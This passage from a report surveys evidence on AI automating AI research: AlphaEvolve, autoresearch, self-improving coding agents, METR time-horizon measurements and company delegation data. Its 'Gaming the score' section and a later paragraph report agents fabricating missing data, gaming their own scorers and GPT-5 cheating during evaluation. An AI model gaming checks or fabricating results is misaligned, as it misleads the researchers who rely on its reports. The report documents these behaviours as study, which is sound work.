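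One of its jobs was to improve how Google assigns work to the machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of processor capacity can't accept another job, so any memory it has left is stranded. A short function ranks the available machines for each job, and the search began with the version that Google was already using. In each cycle, a database supplied an earlier version of the function and Gemini proposed an edit. A simulator then replayed past workloads with the edited function and scored it, and the new version went into the database as material for later proposals. The search ended with this formula:

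score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

c and m are the shares of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that the job would use. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −3, and one with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.6. The job goes to the first machine, because the second would be left with one core and 48 gigabytes that few jobs could use. The formula also outperformed the old one on recent workloads not used in the search. Google then deployed it everywhere, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

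AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of the models it runs on. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in a routine used to train Gemini, which made the routine 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, compared with months for engineers. The routine must have taken up only about 5% of training time, so by Amdahl's law even an infinitely fast version could save no more than that. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, ordinary progress delivers a 1% saving about every three days. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

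In the same work, AlphaEvolve removed unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit for the TPU, Google's AI chip. Chip designers confirmed that the result was correct and added it to an upcoming TPU. Standard design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage, so AlphaEvolve's change probably didn't improve the finished chip.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers were regularly using the system to help design the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said that one counterintuitive circuit it designed had gone into the silicon, but the announcement gives no figures for speed, area or power. It also reports that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. Outside companies have also used the system, including the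 payments company Klarna, which doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

The method therefore works on many kinds of problem, although each one needs its own scorer. It is also good at mathematics, where checking an answer can be easy. Novikov and colleagues tried more than 50 open problems and improved on the best known result in about a fifth of them. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. AlphaEvolve did worse when they used only a small language model, so better models make it better at finding improvements. They had not yet trained a Gemini model on its discoveries, which would be a more direct way for the system to improve the models it runs on.

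### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who now works independently, released a much smaller system called autoresearch. According to the website Garry's List, it has three main files: one that nobody edits, the training code, and a page of instructions written by a person. The agent changes the training code, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and reverts it otherwise.

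Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes worth keeping. With so many attempts, some changes could have passed by luck, so they needed testing elsewhere. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Karpathy then told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and a second round reduced the time to 1.65 hours.

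The experiments were cheap. In a January post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy put the cost of a three-hour training run on eight chips at about $73, or $3 per chip-hour. If each experiment used one chip, 700 of them would have cost about $175, not counting the cost of the agent's own language model. But the larger model was still tiny by current standards, and the training code was only 630 lines long. Karpathy acknowledges that a frontier company's code is far more complex and calls the rest "just engineering". Ho and Whitfill wanted experiments to answer the same question of whether the gains would survive at that scale.

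Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch had rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. Kahn notes that AutoML mostly relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while a language model can read papers, form a hypothesis and write new code. Both AutoML and autoresearch depend on a score that is quick to compute.

### Coding agents in late 2026

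Later systems mostly keep the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and change how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's line of descent is, so a mediocre agent with promising descendants can be worth modifying. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from its attempts at several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another lineage handled the same task. They prove that this speeds up the search under a simplified model in which the effects of separate changes add up.

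According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent both allow the system to edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (November 2026) presents ELITE, a system that improves coding agents without testing the new versions on tasks. It checks only that each version is well formed and runs. On SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same type, ELITE raised the starting agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. Without further changes, ELITE's agents averaged 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 69.3% on Polyglot.

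Task scores therefore added less than three points to a gain of more than 25. One explanation is that the language model already has a good idea of what makes a coding agent effective and can write most of it down without experimenting. If so, much of the improvement is a one-time gain from using that knowledge, and repeating the loop would soon yield less.

### Scaffolding or the model itself

The main objection to the self-improving coding agents is that they improve the scaffolding and leave the model as it was. Chen and colleagues argue that in evolutionary search generally, better search methods can substitute for a larger model, so not all the gains should be credited to the model's ability to improve itself. Better scaffolding is still useful, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's results with a newer model show. But it can only draw out abilities the model already has, and a developer's next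 training run would start without the scaffolding.

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch are partial counter-examples, because they improve the way developers train models. Other systems carry out the training. *EvoMaster* (2026) describes an agent that had to improve a small model with 4 billion parameters (weights) on GPQA, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The agent read the official scoring code, built a dataset and trained a first version, which scored zero on a sample of 20 questions because it had learned to copy out the instructions instead of answering. The agent then changed the format of the training examples and trained a new version, which scored 30.1% on the full test (standard error 2.2 points). Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the agent fixed its mistake but didn't produce a strong model.

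In a much larger demonstration from Amazon, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the whole job of post-training a 30-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles. People set up working training code, then left the system alone for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same code. One reran the baseline to measure random variation, and the others each tried a different kind of change to the data or the training method. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

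The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public competition leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth among roughly 4,000. The agents used that leaderboard between rounds to guide their choices, so the score may slightly overstate the model's ability. Shi and colleagues have since run the same system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison. They also report that an earlier version with specialised agents for data, training and evaluation failed because errors built up as work passed between agents.

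This is the best answer to the objection, since the agents changed a sizeable model's weights and came close to the best human result, but it still isn't a full loop. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts a system as a closed self-improvement loop only if, among other things, it modifies its own data, scaffolding or weights and the next round starts from the modified system. In Amazon's system, each round started from the original model and code, and only the search plan carried over. The model being trained also did none of the research. A company could use such a system to train the model behind its research agents, and the result would depend on whether these puzzle-solving gains extend to research.

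### Gaming the score

A system that selects changes by their score will find changes that raise the score, whether or not they serve the score's purpose. The Darwin Gödel Machine's smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark is a mild case. In a clearer case, Amazon's agents concentrated on equations, the weakest of several puzzle types in their internal test. The equation score rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, and the overall internal score reached a record 0.93 to 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

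The system then began looking for changes that raised the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system recognised that its own measure had become misleading. Chen and colleagues see it as a first sign that a loop can correct its own scorer. But the agent that rewrote the search plan worked under rules it couldn't edit, and those rules already required it to trust the leaderboard and watch the gap between the two scores. People had anticipated the problem and supplied a second measure, without which the record internal scores would have looked like success.

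Agents can also falsify results. Chen and colleagues report that seven leading models behaved dishonestly in 34.2% of cases on SciIntegrity-Bench, which gives research agents tasks they cannot honestly complete. When the necessary data were missing, all seven made some up. Removing the pressure to finish made them much more likely to disclose the fabrication, but they still made up data. A self-improvement loop applies the same pressure, since a version that admits failure scores worse than one that reports a result.

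The risk is greatest when a model judges its own work. In self-rewarding training, a model grades its own answers, so a bias in its grading trains it to produce more of what it overrates. Training can also be unstable when the scorer is unbiased. Chen and colleagues cite experiments on programming tasks in which automatic tests supplied the reward, and performance rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero.

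Some researchers are therefore trying to improve the scorer along with the system. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, evolves its agents and their evaluators together. This may prevent agents from exploiting a fixed test, but it could also let agents and evaluators drift towards the same mistake. Chen and colleagues consider the question open.

### How much of the literature closes the loop

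Chen and colleagues grade systems by who checks the improvement. They also sort their 1,250 papers, which date from 2024 to July 2026, by what the system improves.

| What improves | Examples | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | Revised answers, new tools, scaffolding | 393 |
| The model, through training | Training on its own solutions or on games against itself | 340 |
| The evaluator | Automatic judges, tests, scoring rules | 318 |
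| The research process | AI scientists, searches for new algorithms | 139 |
| Theory, limits and safety (outside the axes) | | 60 |

Closed loops are rare in all four technical categories. The counts are approximate, because keyword rules sorted most of the papers and one person corrected the results. The counts also depend on the survey's choice of searches. About three-quarters of the papers date from 2026, so few have had time to be replicated.

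The survey finds that stronger demonstrated gains go with better checks. Gains are most reliable where a proof checker or program tests can judge the result, and least reliable where only the model itself can judge it. *Self-improving AI systems are emerging, but not in the way people expected* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also names verification as a main barrier to autonomous self-improvement.

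People decided what counted as better for every system described here, including ELITE, even where the search itself used no task scores. Yang told Schlak that people also still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. The demonstrations are good evidence that the loop runs and that some of its gains carry over to other models and tasks, but they are not evidence that gains would keep compounding without a scorer written by people. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "strong" self-improvement for systems that get better at improving and concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached that level.

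Benchmarks with a maximum score are a poor way to look for compounding. An agent at 88% can gain only 12 more points, however good it has become at improving itself. A better experiment would give improvers from successive generations the same starting agent and the same amount of compute, then measure how far each one gets on new tasks. If later improvers got further by a steady or growing margin, that would be direct evidence of compounding. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver is a first step toward such an experiment.

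## Controlled tests: can AI do the work of AI research?

Few demonstrations of programs improving other programs included people doing the same job for comparison. Controlled tests include that comparison, and testers set the task and the measure of success in advance. As of late 2026, leading models usually match or beat skilled people at writing code and running experiments with a clear goal. They are weaker at judging which experiments are worth running, though they have improved at that too.

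### The same developers with and without AI

In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, because developers might otherwise have used it mainly on tasks that suited it, making the comparison unfair. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster.

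That result is out of date because the trial used AI from early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up whose data suggest that newer models make developers meaningfully faster. It is hard to tell how much faster, because developers had changed the way they work.

Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. This biases the measured speedup downwards. Suppose AI lets a developer do half of their tasks three times as fast and has no effect on the others. If the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the trial will find no effect.

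Many developers also run several AI agents at once. Four tasks might take an hour each by hand, but two hours each when four agents work on them in parallel. Timed separately, each task takes twice as long with AI, although the developer finishes all four in two hours instead of four. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and is exploring alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

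The developers' mistaken belief still matters because companies often measure uplift (how many times more a worker produces with AI) by asking their staff. Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to discount the fourfold gain its own staff reported.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Testing AI on its own avoids these difficulties. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a certain type of file from four names, takes a person three seconds. Another, which takes about an hour, is to work out the rules for converting data from one format to another and write a script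 that applies them. Seven are machine learning research problems that each take an expert about eight hours.

Skilled people first did most of the tasks against the clock. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. Each model then made about eight attempts at every task, and a program scored them. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results. In terms of odds, the curve is

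odds of success = (h/t)^k

where t is the task's length for a person, and h and k are numbers that the fit supplies for each model. When t equals h the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 59 is about four times 15, so k is about 1. This model's odds of success are therefore roughly 59 divided by the task's length in minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released later that year, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which makes k about 0.6. The formula then gives these success rates:

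| Length of task for a skilled person | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 43% |

The newer model gained mostly on long tasks. Its 50% horizon was five times as long as the older model's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long. Reliability on longer tasks improved later. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, at four hours.

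A 50% success rate can be enough when failures do little harm and a test detects them, as in the self-improvement loops that discard bad versions. But trying again doesn't always help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

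The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, though it is often mistaken for the time an AI can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than a person would. The people METR timed were also new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that, on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio applied generally, a task that METR counts as two hours would take someone familiar with the code 7 to 24 minutes.

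### Longer horizons and harder tasks

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. It then grew faster, and by early 2026 METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that the model fails. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 completed so many of the hardest tasks that METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

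Adding longer tasks solves that problem but changes what the horizon measures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expands the test set to 228 tasks and increases the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimated horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

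Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which included new and harder tasks and found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original pace. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

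### Errors in the human times

The accuracy of these horizons depends on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR timed a small and biased sample of people. A reanalysis published nine days after the November update suggests that this objection applies more to the length of the horizons than to their growth.

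METR's method treats its estimate of how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead allows for tasks that few people attempted, tasks that nobody completed, and the failed attempts that METR leaves out. In every version of the analysis, the doubling time of the time horizon changed by less than 10%. Overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every model's horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

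The horizons themselves are less certain. Counting failed attempts raises them by 28–47%, because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that many people fail. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 12 hours could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

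ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would understate how long those tasks would take the people who did the easy ones. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

Another problem is that equal growth in the horizon may not mean equal growth in ability. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without that assumption. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although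 both are tenfold increases.

The best models' horizons passed through the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 (about 4 minutes) and o1 in late 2024 (about 40 minutes), so their growth in those years probably exaggerates the gain in ability. The same effect can't explain the growth since then, from about an hour to more than a day.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November update also included open-ended tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

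Even so, METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design can be competent but not worth METR's time to run.

Reinforcement learning may explain part of the gap between coding and judgement, because it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. AI's weakness at designing tests matters particularly for self-improvement, because a loop without people would need AI that can write good scorers.

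### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

Anthropic runs its own tests of individual parts of AI research. In one, it gives each model it releases code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

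This is strong evidence of improvement because the task stayed the same for a year. The comparison with people is less exact, since someone with several weeks might achieve much more than a fourfold speed-up. The figure of 52 also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against treating it as the speed-up to expect in real training. Companies have already optimised the code they use to train frontier models, which leaves much less room for gains.

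AI has also become good at repeating other people's experiments. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and tests whether it can reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later the best scored close to the maximum. Reproducing a result takes much of the same practical skill as producing one, but someone else has already had the idea and shown that it works.

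### Choosing the next step

To test research judgement, Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it identified a moment when the researcher went off course before later recovering. Anthropic gave models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

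Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of cases, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it in 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. When Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already good, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. This shows that the judge doesn't simply favour AI and that the models often fail to improve on a good human decision.

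Combining the two results gives a rough estimate of how a model would do in ordinary work. If researchers choose badly one time in ten, the model's proposal would be better than theirs about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). Researchers would have to choose badly about two-thirds of the time for the model's proposals to be better more than half the time. A model could still be useful for a second opinion, but researchers who have chosen badly usually don't know it yet.

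Another limitation was that the judge had results only for the researcher's choice. Nobody carried out the model's proposal, so the judge's assessment relied on a guess about how it would have turned out. A proposal can sound sensible and still fail for a reason that appears only in the experiment.

Anthropic argues that AI research could speed up greatly even if models never acquire good judgement. It believes most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models already do well. People could then spend their time choosing directions, although the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up would still limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). Compute wasted on bad choices would also matter more relative to labour, because other experiments could have used it.

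### A research project from start to finish

In April 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude agents ran a whole research project on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are.

The score compares the strong model's performance with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

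(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%.

The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% recovered by two human researchers in roughly a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel.

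The agents worked 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a 40-hour week, and used roughly $18,000 of compute. The test shows that a company can quickly buy a lot of extra research labour, at least for a problem with a clear score. Because the agents worked so many more hours than the researchers, it doesn't show that an hour of an agent's work is worth more than an hour of a researcher's.

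The agents' result also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those in Anthropic's products. Anthropic gives no specific reason. The method may have worked only on smaller models, or the agents may have fitted it too closely to the test after trying many ideas against the same score. Either would matter for a self-improvement loop, which needs discoveries that also work on frontier models.

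### Clean tasks and real research

Kwa and colleagues at METR rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations or the need to coordinate with others in real time. With each additional kind, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. However, messiness did not visibly slow the models' improvement. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between early 2023 and 2025 for both the cleaner and the messier tasks.

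That finding may not extend to research. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Automatic scoring also makes models look more useful than they are. In later work, METR found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be unsuitable for the project. Models may exploit the scoring too, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes many cases of GPT-5 cheating during its evaluation. METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious attempts, which people then review.

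*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, on real work at AI companies, AI reaches 80% success only on jobs that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, much shorter than the equivalent for METR's tasks. Part of the difference is that the companies' human times come from employees who know their own code, while METR's came from contractors who were new to the code.

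Choosing a research problem is harder to test than solving one, because the value of the choice may not be clear for a year or more. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models after one year would have horizons about ten times as long as that of the model that made the choice.

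## Company records: how much AI development is delegated to AI

The best evidence of how much ordinary work companies hand over to AI comes from their own code repositories, agent logs and staff surveys, parts of which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published during 2026. Controlled tests can't show this because they fix the task in advance. AI writes most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI's agents log more working hours than its researchers do. But OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two hours or more without help, and Anthropic's eightfold rise in code probably means its researchers get only two or three times as much done.

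### Code and code review at Anthropic

Claude wrote a few per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80%. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code, and the remaining code includes files that other software generates automatically. Its leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

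The number of lines of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose as agents began to work alone for longer. It reached about 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

One reason is that some of the new code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they saved Anthropic four years of labour only if it would otherwise have spent that long on them.

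Claude has also become more reliable on vague assignments. Anthropic has another copy of Claude judge whether each coding session clearly succeeded without corrections from the user. On open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, compared with the two to three days such work would normally take. The success rate is uncertain because a Claude judge may miss the same mistakes as the Claude agent, and engineers may change what they ask for as the models improve.

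Engineers can direct several agents at once, but they can't read code as fast as the agents write it. Human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic, as Amdahl's law would predict. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, the reviewer found about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had led to incidents on claude.ai. People also need to stay skilled enough to review the code. When Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, some were already worried about losing technical depth.

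Anthropic's broadest measure is its R&D Automation Index, a prototype based on Slack messages and other internal records. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that AL4 accounted for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so most of the work was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely.

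The index may exaggerate how sudden the change was, because a small improvement in the models can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at once. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

### Agents at OpenAI and Google

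OpenAI publishes less about its code and more about what its agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than staff. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the figure was 5.7 agent-days per researcher per calendar day by October, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. At OpenAI's customer prices, the median researcher's agents cost about $2,400 a day.

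Hours and spending measure how much staff use agents, but both include failed attempts. OpenAI therefore also uses an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. A November sequel, also called *Research acceleration*, gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that some of the improvement could be due to researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

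Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Agents are best at monitoring processes and explaining things, and worst at building systems that other work depends on, including the environments that supply tasks and scores for training the next model. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments, and that work they report as finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

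OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the agents' output.

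Some evidence suggests that AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas for both models. These are recollections from a few people, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged in conversation.

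Google has published less evidence. It reported success rates by task length for its model Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period, so they don't show a trend. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research with people still involved, but has not significantly accelerated the research from end to end. AI can still do valuable individual jobs. In an early demonstration described in The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Argon*, a team of Argon agents found memory savings that freed more than 300 tebibytes across Google's data centres.

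### From lines of code to research output

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, calculated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code implies for researcher uplift. Kwa divides research into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues, and assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on each. If AI doesn't help with the other half, the simplest version of the model gives

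uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time previously spent on coding. Additional code adds less and less value because the other work has not grown with it.

This version assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. Kwa also tried other values, using the CES function. Let s be the speed-up in coding per hour, U the uplift and M the rise in code output. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way,

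U = [½ · s^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

M = s^σ · U^(1−σ)

Setting M to 8 and solving for s and U gives:

| σ | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, an eightfold rise in output requires AI to make coding extremely fast, because researchers move their time away from coding. A much smaller speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute, since they then spend most of their time on it.

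The result is more sensitive to the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was 30% instead of 50%, the simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9, and if it was 70%, 4.3.

The calculation also assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise, because output more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026 while the models' style changed little.

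Some code works but adds almost nothing to research, such as a tool somebody builds because it now takes only ten minutes. Nate Rush, who also works at METR, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half of the code might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and an uplift of 1.6. Merged code also includes features for Anthropic's products, which can bring in customers without helping to train the next model. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind it.

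Even a correct figure for uplift would overstate how much faster the company's research becomes, since research also needs compute. Kwa uses an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research grows as uplift to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 then makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed would require an uplift of 3.5. This roughly matches Anthropic's own assessment. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast.

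### What staff surveys add

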